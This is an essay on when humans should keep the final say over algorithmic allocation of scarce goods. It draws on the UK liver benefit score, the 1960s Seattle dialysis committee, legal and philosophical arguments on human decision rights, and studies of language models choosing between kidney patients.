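# When keeping humans in charge of AI allocation decisions is worth its cost

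## How scarce goods are allocated, and where AI and people enter the decision

An allocation decision determines who gets a good when there is not enough for everyone who needs it. Donor organs are the standard example, and others include intensive-care beds and vaccines early in an epidemic. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, describe two older examples. In the 1940s an expert committee gave the new drug penicillin to American soldiers before civilians, without asking the public. In the 1960s committees in Seattle chose patients for scarce dialysis machines, partly by their "social worth". Software now does some of this work, and it ranks the patients for many donated livers.

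Every allocation decision has three layers. Someone chooses the goals, such as saving the most lives or helping the sickest. Someone turns those goals into an allocation rule, which states the criteria and weights for ranking or choosing claimants. Then a person or a machine makes the case decision by applying the rule or a judgment to one claimant.

American organ law separates the layers of the decision. *Allocation of organs*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the goals, including making the best use of donated organs, avoiding futile transplants and ranking patients by medical urgency. A board writes the detailed policy for each organ. Transplant programmes can still decline an offer, so clinicians keep part of the decision in each case. An objection to using machines at one layer need not apply to the others. For example, a hospital can let software apply a rule that only people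 may change.

### Principles of allocation

Persad and colleagues group allocation principles by the value behind them. Treating people equally leads to a lottery or to first come, first served. Giving priority to the worst-off leads to treating the sickest or the youngest first. Maximising total benefit means saving the most lives or the most years of life. Some principles favour people for their usefulness, such as health workers in an epidemic.

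Each principle has a known weakness. A lottery is hard to corrupt, but it gives the same chance to a patient who would gain forty years and one who would gain four months. Waiting time favours people who are well informed and can travel quickly, even though it looks neutral. Treating the sickest first satisfies the urge to rescue, but it can send a liver to someone who will barely benefit and pass over a healthier patient whose disease is advancing. Maximising years of life leaves out how those years are spread among people.

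Persad and colleagues reject both sickest-first and first come, first served, and recommend combining several other principles. But in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* (2016), a survey of 1,267 people, 83.8% of lay respondents called sickest-first fair for donor organs, and 69.5% said the same of a waiting list. General practitioners gave their highest rating to prognosis, at 79.7%, and both groups thought a lottery very unfair. Better data cannot resolve this disagreement because, as Persad and colleagues put it, "there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation".

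### One liver, from donor to surgeon

Britain used to allocate donor livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose the patient by need, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. In late 2013, a working group began looking for a system that would minimise deaths on the waiting list and maximise survival from the day a patient joined it. A year later it recommended offering each liver to the patient who stood to gain most. That scheme started in March 2018, and the current rule is in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025).

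Hospital staff begin the process by collecting the donor's details and phoning them in to a national office, Hub Operations. Clinicians have already registered their patients, with test results and diagnoses.

Software then builds the order of offers. Super-urgent patients with a compatible blood group come first, starting with the one who has waited longest. Several smaller priority groups follow, including patients with hepatoblastoma, a childhood liver cancer. If no one in these groups takes the liver, the software randomly chooses between two lists. It has a 90% chance of choosing the list of adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and a 10% chance of choosing a list of patients with rarer conditions, whom it ranks by waiting time.

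On the larger list, the ranking depends on a predicted benefit. The software considers patients whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's and uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood sodium and kidney support, and 6 about the donor. Allen and colleagues describe the two statistical models behind the score, both built from registry data: one predicts survival on the waiting list, the other survival after a transplant. The score is the difference:

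benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

NHS Blood and Transplant explains the benefit of a transplant as the difference between the areas under two survival curves, one with the transplant and one without. In an invented example, patient A would live six months without a transplant and two years with this liver, a gain of one and a half years. Patient B would live one year without it and four years with it, a gain of three years. B ranks first, although A is sicker and would get the liver under a sickest-first rule. The software calculates scores to five decimal places and breaks any remaining tie by registration number.

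People re-enter the decision when Hub Operations offers the liver to the top-ranked patient's hospital, which has 45 minutes to answer. The surgeon weighs the risks of this organ against the risk of waiting for another, and often refuses. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports a median of two named offers per donor and a maximum of 18. Of 4,910 livers that reached the two adult lists, surgeons accepted and transplanted 2,598 through named offers. Centres declined another 2,006 livers at every stage, and surgeons transplanted 777 of those after fast-track offers.

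A surgeon who refuses a liver is making an override, a human decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. The override is narrow because the surgeon cannot give the liver to a different patient on the ward. In an ordinary case, then, no person compares the first patient on the list with the second. People choose the rule that ranks the patients, and the surgeon can refuse the resulting offer.

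People also maintain the rule. In May 2023 they set the score's factor for being in hospital to zero, although it was a statistically significant predictor. In September 2019 an untested software change altered how many patients appeared on the list of named offers, and it stayed in place for eight days.

None of this applies to livers from donors who died when their heart stopped. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that doctors at the nearest transplant centre decide who gets those. Over the ninety months, 6,691 of the livers offered came from these donors and 6,147 from donors declared dead by brain-death criteria, though far fewer of the first group were fit for use.

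### Speed, stakes and reversibility

Emergency triage is much faster. A nurse sorts arriving patients within minutes, mainly by urgency and need, which Bioethics Today's *Pandemic Justice* names as the key issues in the emergency room. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, point out that staff may weigh such factors intuitively, without writing down the weights. The nurse can move a patient up the queue when their condition changes, whereas no one can reallocate a liver after the transplant. But a mistake about a stroke or a hidden bleed may do permanent harm before anyone notices it.

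A welfare eligibility decision takes days or weeks. An official or a computer program checks income, household and other facts against legal criteria. Claimants usually do not compete for a single item, but the budget that funds their payments is limited. A wrongful refusal can cause a family to miss rent and meals. An appeal can restore the payment with arrears, but it cannot restore a home the family has lost in the meantime.

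### Four ways to divide the work

People and algorithms can share case decisions in four main ways.

| Arrangement | What the algorithm does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides alone | Nothing, or supplies background facts | Judge each case, perhaps under written guidance | A centre's doctors choosing who gets a liver from a donor whose heart stopped |
| Human final say | Recommends | Accept or override in each case | A surgeon answering a named liver offer |
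| Algorithm decides, people hear appeals | Makes the case decision | Reconsider the cases that claimants contest | A benefits system with a right to human review |
| Algorithm decides, people set and audit the rule | Makes the case decision | Write, test and correct the rule | The order of patients on the adult liver lists |

The liver scheme appears in three of the rows, and most real systems are similar mixtures. The usual phrase in law and policy, "human in the loop", blurs the differences between the rows. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses it for a person who takes part in an individual algorithmic decision, and "on the loop" for one who oversees the process. European law gives people a right to obtain human intervention in certain automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes a lack of guidance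 on how to judge the quality of a review afterwards. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that British and EU law concentrate on certain set-ups, which may not achieve what lawmakers want and can leave a person to take the blame for failures outside their control.

### Kinds of algorithm

Algorithms differ in how much of the rule a person can see. A fixed scoring formula has explicit weights. The best-known in this field is MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, which uses three blood tests to estimate how urgently a patient needs a transplant. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues report that transplant units have ranked patients by it since the early 2000s. The British benefit score is a longer formula of the same type, with weights that come from past data but stay fixed until people change them.

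A learned predictor uses machine learning to find patterns in past records, and may be too complex for anyone to follow. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tests such models on predicting which kidneys risk going to waste if staff offer them strictly in priority order. At one setting, the most accurate model reached 0.815, compared with about 0.74 for a calibrated version of the usual clinical score. The researchers had to make a moral choice about how bad it is to bypass the queue needlessly compared with risking the loss of a kidney, because they could not get this weighting from the training records. At this setting, a needless bypass counted half as much.

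Designers can also hide the choice of goals from themselves. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues contrast programming the weights directly, say 70% for urgency and 30% for predicted survival, with training a system on earlier human decisions. Training avoids an awkward argument about weights, but it carries over whatever biases the earlier committees had.

Language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots, can be given even more of the decision. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) gave models a table of candidates' gender, ethnicity, education, employment and days on the waiting list, and asked them to rank the candidates by "allocation priority". One version of the prompt named no principle or weights, so the model had to settle all three layers at once. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked nine models to choose between two patients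 who differed in such things as age, health and drinking habits, using questions that earlier studies had asked people. Chatbots choose faster and more confidently than doctors but with less nuance, according to Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026). UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* describes a group of language-model agents built to imitate a liver transplant selection committee and run on past cases.

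The algorithms that now rank patients for organs are mostly fixed formulas, and most work on using AI for this is still research. In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026), a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues write that relatively few AI applications have entered routine practice and that AI should "augment, not replace" human expertise. A Valencian project to match livers with recipients was still in development and clinical validation in September 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La IA con sello valenciano que busca al mejor receptor* (2026).

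### What the human is for

Crootof and colleagues observe that policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely state what that person should do. They identify nine possible jobs, and four of them dominate the debate about allocation.

The most obvious role for a person in these decisions is correcting errors, which includes catching plain mistakes, countering bias and noticing when a sound general prediction does not fit the individual. For example, a risk estimate that assumes a blood transfusion is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses one. Crootof and colleagues describe a system that lacked this check, Michigan's MIDAS software, which accused unemployment claimants of fraud and began to seize wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have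 differed from the rest, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how much review helped, but a 44% error rate gives little reason for confidence that review alone is enough.

A human may also be there to give reasons, so that a claimant can accept the decision or contest it. This works only if that human understands why the algorithm produced its result, because otherwise the explanation is made up afterwards.

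Respect is harder to define. On a strong view, a human decision-maker honours the patient's dignity simply by being human. On a weaker view, the decision-maker shows respect by hearing the patient's circumstances and letting the patient respond. On that view, a good appeals process might show as much respect as having a human decide every case.

The fourth job is bearing blame. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person can fairly answer for a decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Without these, the person becomes what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame to protect the system and its builders.

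The other five jobs are to take over when the system fails, slow it down, help users deal with it, preserve employment, and show that someone has acted on the risk. Several of the nine jobs have nothing to do with accuracy, and a regulator might want a human for one of them even where the human makes the results worse. The outcome loss of a way of deciding is the lives, health or welfare lost by using it instead of the best available one. The dispute over who should decide is about what each of the four arrangements gains in correction, reasons, respect and accountability, and how large its outcome loss is.

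## The case for letting the algorithm decide

People who would leave case decisions to an algorithm usually start with the benefits lost when humans decide instead. Suppose a society has agreed on a goal, such as gaining the most years of life from each donated liver, and an algorithm serves that goal better than clinicians who judge case by case. Each time a clinician departs from the algorithm's ranking and does worse, somebody loses years of life. On this view, a human decision needs as much justification as an automated one because it can also harm people.

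### Victims nobody can name

The liver example shows how the loss arises. Patient B would gain three years from the liver and patient A one and a half. A doctor free to choose might give it to A, who is sicker and lying on the ward, which would lose one and a half years of expected life. B would probably never hear of the decision. No one could prove afterwards that it harmed B, because three years is the average gain for patients like B, and B might have died in surgery.

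Overrides can also help, when the doctor knows something that the algorithm leaves out. The argument therefore concerns the balance over many cases:

outcome loss from overrides = benefit lost through mistaken overrides − benefit gained through sound ones

If doctors override an organ-allocation algorithm 100 times, gaining a year of life in 40 cases and losing a year in 60, the net loss is 20 years of life. Yet all 100 recipients know that a doctor's decision got them an organ, while the patients the algorithm would have chosen don't know they missed out.

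The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) makes the same point about welfare in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing help because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person investigated and found the mistake. Human review seems to have almost no downside in her story, which leaves out the claimants Huq calls the "Elizabeth Taylors", whom the system correctly refuses but who win on appeal anyway. Where money is limited, an award to one of them may leave nothing for a needy family whose story is never told. Huq would judge a system by "the overall mix of wrongful human or machine decisions".

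His other example is Flint, Michigan, which in 2018, under pressure from residents, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. People went back to choosing where to dig, and they found bad pipes at a far lower rate. Households with bad pipes had no way of knowing that the city would have reached them sooner with the tool.

This argument assumes the goal is settled, but lay people and doctors disagree about whether it should be to rescue the sickest. If it should, A is the one harmed by the benefit ranking. Even an agreed goal needs a measure, and the British liver score counts expected survival but not quality of life. A doctor who departs from the score because of something it omits has not necessarily made a mistake.

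Solove and Matsumi (2024) object to the claim that human flaws justify automation. They argue that automated decisions rely too much on quantifiable data and neglect the rest, which changes the decision itself. If they are right, comparing the error rates of people and machines may mean comparing answers to two different questions. The objection is weaker when nearly everyone cares about one measurable outcome, such as surviving an operation, than when a claimant's need has many aspects.

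### The Seattle dialysis committee

Critics also accuse human judges of being inconsistent and of favouring people they identify with, faults that have little to do with average accuracy. The committee that rationed dialysis in Seattle in the 1960s is a famous example.

Chronic kidney failure was always fatal until March 1960, when doctors in Seattle gave a patient a Teflon tube that let them connect him to a dialysis machine repeatedly. *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010), a history of the invention, describes the centre that opened in January 1962 with three machines, enough for about nine patients. Doctors screened out medically unsuitable patients. To choose among the rest, the county medical society appointed seven unpaid, anonymous people: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

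The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) interviewed all seven members for *Life* magazine. The doctors had given them almost no guidance, and one doctor admitted, "We really dumped it on them." The members talked about drawing lots, then made a list of factors that included age, sex, marital status, dependants, net worth, education, occupation and "future potential". They excluded anyone from outside Washington state because its taxpayers had funded the research.

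Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. Five patients were competing for two places. The housewife on the committee noted that a chemist and an accountant were well educated. The surgeon liked a businessman whose church work suggested character, and the lawyer replied that this character would also help him endure a lingering death. The labour leader considered the wives' chances of remarrying if their husbands died. A woman from Walla Walla became a weaker candidate because her husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle. After an hour and a half, the committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children.

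Patients also had to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years, according to a 1965 television documentary that Sanford describes. The town of Shelton held pancake breakfasts and bake sales to raise the money for a young milkman, who got his place. A war veteran withdrew because he did not want his neighbours' charity. In a 1967 law review article, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of applying a "middle-class suburban value system" that counted against nonconformists like Henry David Thoreau.

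The "God Committee" turned away fewer people than its nickname suggests. Christopher Blagg, a former director of the centre, estimates that it considered 80 medically suitable patients between 1962 and 1967 and accepted 60, according to University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*. But medical screening had already excluded many others. Blagg defends the committee because the shortage of machines and money meant someone had to choose. It stopped selecting patients in 1971, when there was enough money to treat everyone suitable.

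Social circumstances also influenced dialysis decisions outside Seattle. *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, recalls a London dialysis pioneer who thought the best candidates had a stable marriage, their own home and sufficient income. *Disparities in dialysis allocation* describes a Cape Town hospital where a committee was still allocating dialysis between 2008 and 2012, partly on the basis of a social worker's assessment. Requiring transplant candidates to have followed medical advice still involves judging their character. *Should Adherence to Medical Recommendations Be a Requirement for Kidney Transplant Candidacy?* (2026) warns that this requirement can worsen inequalities, because cost, side effects and distrust of doctors all affect whether patients take their medicines.

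The Seattle case is better evidence for fixed rules than for machines. Sanders and Dukeminier looked at several other ways of selecting patients and thought any of them better than ad hoc comparisons of social worth. A clerk could apply most of these rules. Software trained on the committee's choices might well have favored churchgoing fathers more consistently than the committee did.

Huq cites American criminal sentencing as evidence of inconsistency on a larger scale. Federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, in effect a very simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial gaps. The comparison is useful because the same court system worked under both mandatory and advisory guidelines, although a prison sentence is not a scarce good.

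### Danaher's defence of some responsibility gaps

The Seattle doctors wanted a committee partly to spare themselves the burden of choosing patients. The committee's surgeon told Alexander that he slept better after a committee case than after deciding one of his own cases. But when he heard that a rejected patient had died, he felt deep regret and wondered whether the committee had chosen the wrong man.

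John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) starts from burdens of this kind and argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004. People normally blame a machine's designers or operators because they control what it does, but that control weakens when the machine learns from experience. Most later writers have tried to close the gap or have denied that it exists.

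Danaher's argument begins with a doctor who can save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both. He thinks the doctor's duty to the patient who died persists as regret, or what philosophers call a moral remainder. Some philosophers see no dilemma here, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and others would decide by counting the years of healthy life at stake. Danaher borrows his explanation from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who likened conflicts between duties to conflicts between desires rather than beliefs. Someone who learns that a wedding took place on a Saturday stops believing that it was on a Friday, but someone who chooses between two ways of spending the summer may still want the one they gave up.

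Danaher, drawing on Lisa Tessman, adds that such remainders are likely to be common because human values do not reduce to a single scale and no person can replace another. He calls these conflicts "tragic choices", a broader category than tragic trade-offs between two sacred values. Readers who reject the philosophy can still accept the weaker premise that the people deciding see the conflict as real or are unsure how to resolve it.

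People cope with such choices in three ways, and the Seattle interviews happen to illustrate all of them.

- **Illusion.** The banker told himself that the committee was only "picking guinea pigs for experimental purposes", and admitted that he was rationalising. Illusion spares people distress and lets them act, but it suppresses the truth and can collapse.
- **Delegation.** The doctors handed the choice to the committee. This may bring in someone better placed to decide, but it can also concentrate the burden on a few people. Danaher gives the example of the moderators who view traumatising material so that other social media users need not see it. People who delegate too often may also lose the ability to make moral decisions.
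- **Taking responsibility.** The minister said that if he ever met a man he had voted against, he would tell him his reasons. This develops moral character, but it also invites excessive guilt and scapegoating, especially when every available option was bad.

A hospital can let an algorithm decide who gets a ventilator without passing the distress of choosing to someone else, because as far as anyone knows, today's systems do not suffer. Danaher points out that this works only if people accept the responsibility gap, meaning that no person is answerable for the result. If they insist on holding a doctor or an official responsible, that person takes on the burden again, so in some cases it is better to leave the gap open.

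The word "sometimes" is essential to his claim, which covers only tragic choices made by systems that are reliable and engage with the moral trade-offs. The claim also requires people to keep making enough decisions themselves to maintain their moral judgment. It would fail for any future machine that could feel the distress itself.

One objection is that a lottery would relieve people just as well. Danaher accepts lotteries where the claims are evenly balanced, but a hospital system dividing its budget between treatments usually wants someone or something to weigh the reasons. A machine can take more variables into account than a person can.

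The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that responsibility cannot be delegated. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget and the result is bad, they are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies with an analogy from Joseph Raz's theory of legal authority. Two farmers who disagree about a field may be right to go to an arbitrator, and they can be blameless for that choice whatever the arbitrator decides. He adds that blame for a tragic choice is often unfair anyway, so avoiding it through delegation may do no harm.

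A related worry is "agency laundering", in which an organisation uses a machine to obscure its own part in causing harm. Critics say Facebook did this when it blamed a complex algorithm for antisemitic advertising categories. Danaher would require open deliberation before anyone delegates a choice, including on whether the choice really is tragic. He suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people for serious unexpected harm.

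These replies defend a doctor who accepts the machine's choice between two dying patients, but they are a much weaker defense of the people who write and maintain the rule. People chose the split between the two British adult liver lists and can revise it, so they can fairly be asked to defend it. The untested software change of 2019 was an avoidable error rather than a tragic choice.

The last objection is that algorithms can make tragic choices harder to live with, because programmers have to state trade-offs that a human judge could leave vague. For example, researchers studying a criminal risk score found that it could not satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once. Danaher concedes this, but says designers could sometimes leave the weighting opaque on purpose. This is the weakest part of his case, because he allows delegation only to systems that engage with the trade-offs,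 and outsiders would find that difficult to check if the weighting were opaque. Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the article for the legal journal Jotwell in 2022, admired it but still expected to argue for closing such gaps.

### A well-calibrated decision instead of a human one

Huq finds no principle that would justify the European right to human intervention, or any general right to a human decision.

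Machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do, and a human reviewer can introduce new ones, so accuracy does not justify keeping a human in charge. Dignity does not clearly favour a human either, since a hurried official can humiliate a claimant. Officials already make many important decisions without explaining them, so the state's duty to give reasons is not a decisive argument for requiring a human. Algorithms may concentrate power in governments and large companies, but Huq doubts that scattered individuals could correct this by demanding human decisions one at a time.

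Huq gives more attention to the claimant's interest in supplying missing facts, as Catherine Taylor could have done. An appeal would have helped her, but the people most likely to appeal may be those with money and education, whether or not the machine was wrong about them. If the law lists the facts that count, any new facts a claimant supplies may be irrelevant. If the data omit something that matters, Huq would correct the data for everyone.

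*When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, a Psyche article that restates the argument for general readers, applies it to school grades. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams and estimated the grades of 175,000 students, partly from their schools' past data. If such estimates favour students at wealthy schools, appeals could worsen the unfairness, because wealthy families are better able to challenge low grades and the inflated grades stay in place.

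In his view, people should have "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The system must use sound training data, meet professional standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. He would enforce this mainly through compulsory audits or an ombudsman. These would check how often the system errs and whom the errors affect, and the designer would have to justify its choices against the best available technology.

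Michigan's unemployment system is a hard case for Huq, because its fraud findings were wrong much less often when people took part. Psyche reports an error rate of about 85% for the algorithm alone, which is lower than the audit's figure but still much higher than the rate when people took part. Huq answers that the results with people involved were not much better than a coin toss, and that what matters is whether any affordable system can detect fraud reliably. That is a good reason to replace the system, and an audit protects future claimants. But a claimant whose wages the state is already seizing needs someone to reopen the case now. Huq accepts that even a good system will wrong some people in this way, as criminal courts do, and does not think that each error establishes a right to a human decision.

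The legal scholar Cary Coglianese agrees with Huq in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, and suggests that people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision where machines do better. Huq would not use machines where the data are inadequate, where nothing measurable can stand in for the result people want, or where the decision requires an ethical judgment. Choosing between saving the sickest patient and gaining the most years of life is an ethical judgment, so under Huq's limits a machine may calculate the liver score only after people have decided what it should reward.

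## The case for a human decision in every case

Unlike Huq, some writers think people should decide each case as well as choose the rules. They argue that no rule can anticipate every relevant fact, that those who judge should be open to judgment themselves, that anyone refused something vital deserves an answer from a person, and that a good decision-maker notices when a choice is hard. The human has a different role under each argument, so an arrangement that satisfies one can fail another. Only some of the arguments still hold when the human makes more mistakes than the machine.

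### Individual justice

A rule sorts people by facts chosen in advance. Suppose a benefits office stops payments to anyone who misses two interviews, because most people who do so have found work. One claimant missed both while caring for her dying father. The office can add an exception for her, but a later claimant will have a reason nobody thought of. An official who hears each claimant's reason can see when the rule does not fit the case.

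Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. He argues that many defences of human judgment implicitly rely on this ideal, and that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that predictive algorithms in the courts draw their authority from patterns across a population, whereas the law has traditionally drawn its credibility from a careful look at the individual. If Geddes is right, adding more data will not remove the conflict, because the algorithm will still treat the person as one of a group with similar data.

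But human experts generalise as well. A doctor who expects a patient to live two years with a new liver relies on what happened to earlier patients. Nobody can make a prediction without generalising, so Binns's ideal is a poor standard for estimates of survival. It suits questions about what a rule means in an odd case, such as whether two people who share a house but not their money count as one household.

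To do individual justice, the official needs facts that the algorithm lacks, enough time to look for them and the authority to depart from the rule. A letter or a medical file can supply those facts without a meeting, but a meeting often helps because claimants may not know which part of their story matters until somebody asks.

The argument is even weaker if the human is less accurate than the rule overall. Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit and the rule gets 20 unusual cases wrong. Officials who review every claim correct 15 of these but make mistakes in 30 ordinary cases. Their review helps in the unusual cases, which the argument is about, but raises the total number of wrong decisions from 20 to 35. Individual attention harms the 30 people with new errors, which makes it harder to argue that everyone is entitled to it even if errors increase. It would be better to send only the unusual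 cases to an official. The office would have to rely on claimants or staff to identify them, because the rule's data does not include what makes them unusual.

### Role reversibility

A juror who convicts a neighbour lives under the same criminal law and could be the defendant next year. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that people who judge should be able to find themselves in the position of the person judged. In their view, this gives the decision a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes judgment a form of self-rule, in which citizens answer to each other. They think the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges when it has robot defendants. They do not claim that juries arose because jurors could also be defendants, but they count this among the best reasons to keep juries.

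In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) mean their argument to hold even if the human is less accurate. They call role reversibility a deontic reason, meaning one that rests on duty and not on results, so it would justify keeping some judgments human even if machines became better in every utilitarian sense. They also connect it to mercy, since someone who can imagine being on trial may decide not to impose a punishment that the law allows. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle.

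A review in Jotwell places the argument in the classic rule-of-law tradition and observes that many legal scholars now treat standardisation through software and data as an ideal. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that role reversibility is an ideal of democratic government but replies that it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve by other means. One such end might be to stop judges from imposing burdens that they will never bear. A machine has no comfortable position to protect, and the legislators who write its rules can be made subject to them. Democracy might then require role reversibility only of human judges.

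Mercy raises a further difficulty when goods are scarce. A judge can show mercy to one defendant without sentencing another in his place, but a doctor who gives patient A the liver out of mercy takes it from patient B, who may have just as strong a claim on the doctor's sympathy. The doctor is then favoring whichever patient he happens to be thinking about.

Sharing a risk with applicants does not guarantee fair judgment. All seven members of the Seattle dialysis committee could have developed kidney failure, and they still weighed church work and net worth. People probably find it easiest to imagine being someone like themselves. Many welfare officials, meanwhile, have secure jobs and may never expect to claim the benefits they administer. A panel that included former claimants would come closer to the ideal than a single career official.

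A juror sits in the same room as the defendant, which can prompt the thought that they could trade places. An official who sees only a file has less to prompt that thought, although role reversibility does not strictly require the two sides to meet.

### Respect and answerability

A person refused a vital good can reasonably ask why, and who is responsible for the decision. Software can print a list of reasons, but nobody can question it about them, discipline it or vote it out. On this argument, a refusal for which no person is responsible treats the claimant as an item to process. Jerry Mashaw's work on dignity in administrative process and Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* are well-known legal treatments of the concern. The view remains common in medicine. The physician Arthur Lazarus defends it in *AI in organ transplantation should assist, not decide* (2026), which accepts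 that algorithms can rank candidates fast but wants organ allocation to stay accountable to people.

The argument sets a demanding standard: the human must have the information and power that Crootof and colleagues consider necessary for fair blame, and must face some consequence if the reasons they give turn out to be bad. An official who reads out a score they can neither explain nor change is being polite, which has some value, but is not answering for the decision. Huq replies that officials already make many decisions without giving reasons, but this shows that states often fall short of the standard rather than that claimants are wrong to want it.

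If the human is only slightly less accurate than the AI, many people might still accept a few more errors in return for someone who has to explain them. But human control becomes harder to defend as the gap grows, because the decision-maker owes reasons to everyone affected. Suppose a doctor overrides the liver ranking and chooses A over B, knowing that such overrides lead to more deaths on average. If B's family asked why B did not get the liver, "we wanted a person to decide" would be a poor answer. A doctor who took answerability seriously would often follow the more accurate method and explain why.

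Someone can be answerable for a decision without any contact with the claimant, but showing respect by listening requires some exchange, if only by telephone or letter. Citizens hold ministers responsible for decisions made by officials whom neither the minister nor the citizen has met. The head of an agency could answer for an algorithm in the same way, provided they had chosen it, understood it and could withdraw it. Answerability is therefore a reason to have an identifiable person with real power over the system, but not a reason to have a person decide each case. Whether being heard and given reasons makes people more willing to accept a refusal is a separate, empirical question.

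### Hesitation as moral perception

Someone who hesitates between two patients may have grasped that either choice will bring a serious loss. If so, hesitation is a sign of moral perception, and a system that answers instantly may be missing something even when its answer is defensible. Two studies of kidney allocation, one of people and one of language models, provide some evidence about this.

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for kidney allocation. They discussed which facts about a patient should count, then made three choices, each between two patients. In the first pair, two facts that the participant had called relevant favoured different patients. The other two pairs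 were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers when asked again. Each profile listed the years of life the patient would gain, dependants, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

Fourteen participants chose the same patient in one of the shared pairs, and 12 did in the other. Six of the 20 expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and four changed an opinion during the interview. One first said working hours should not matter, then decided they might indicate quality of life after the transplant. Another participant said after choosing, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

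The changes of mind suggest that hesitation can be useful, because these participants found considerations they had missed. But difficulty also led people to simplify. One participant, "in a spot of indecisiveness", chose by years of life gained. Another thought the arguments cancelled out and picked the patient who had waited longest. Participants could say which facts mattered more to them, but not by how much.

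Most participants did not want a machine to take over. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 recommended caution and substantial human oversight. One liked the idea of letting the computer do "the cold math" to avoid guilt, which is close to the relief Danaher describes. Another feared a decision-maker with no sense that a person's life has value. Discussions among twenty lay people about imaginary patients cannot show how common these attitudes are, or how transplant doctors hesitate over real patients.

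### What language models did with the same kind of choice

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one experiment, each model chose between patients in 14 pairs that varied by age, drinking and number of dependants, and the researchers repeated the set 60 times. The models mostly agreed with the human majority when patients differed only in age or drinking. They were less reliable about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to prefer the patient with fewer.

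The differences grew when several facts conflicted. 289 people had also judged 28 of the pairs of patients. They generally put youth ahead of light drinking, but made exceptions when the younger patient drank heavily and was in poor health. Many models put light drinking first, while two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. The earlier researchers had designed a third set of choices to be controversial. In these, the models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours, and less to time on the waiting list.

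The models' answers also varied less than people's. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the most common choice, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the eight models with reported figures. The human figure is evidence of disagreement among people, which is different from hesitation within one person. To measure hesitation, the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, and people used it far more often than any model did.

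According to Penn State University's September 2026 account of *Who Gets the Kidney?*, the people in this comparison were research participants with no specified medical training, although Euronews described them as doctors. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model is more or less hesitant than a transplant surgeon.

Changing the prompt barely changed the models' behaviour. The researchers replaced the coin flip with four other options: that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that they were too similar, or that the model needed more information. Indecision stayed rare under every wording, although the wording had some effect on two models. When the researchers asked each question without including the earlier ones, three models chose the coin flip slightly more often, but their answers were no closer to people's.

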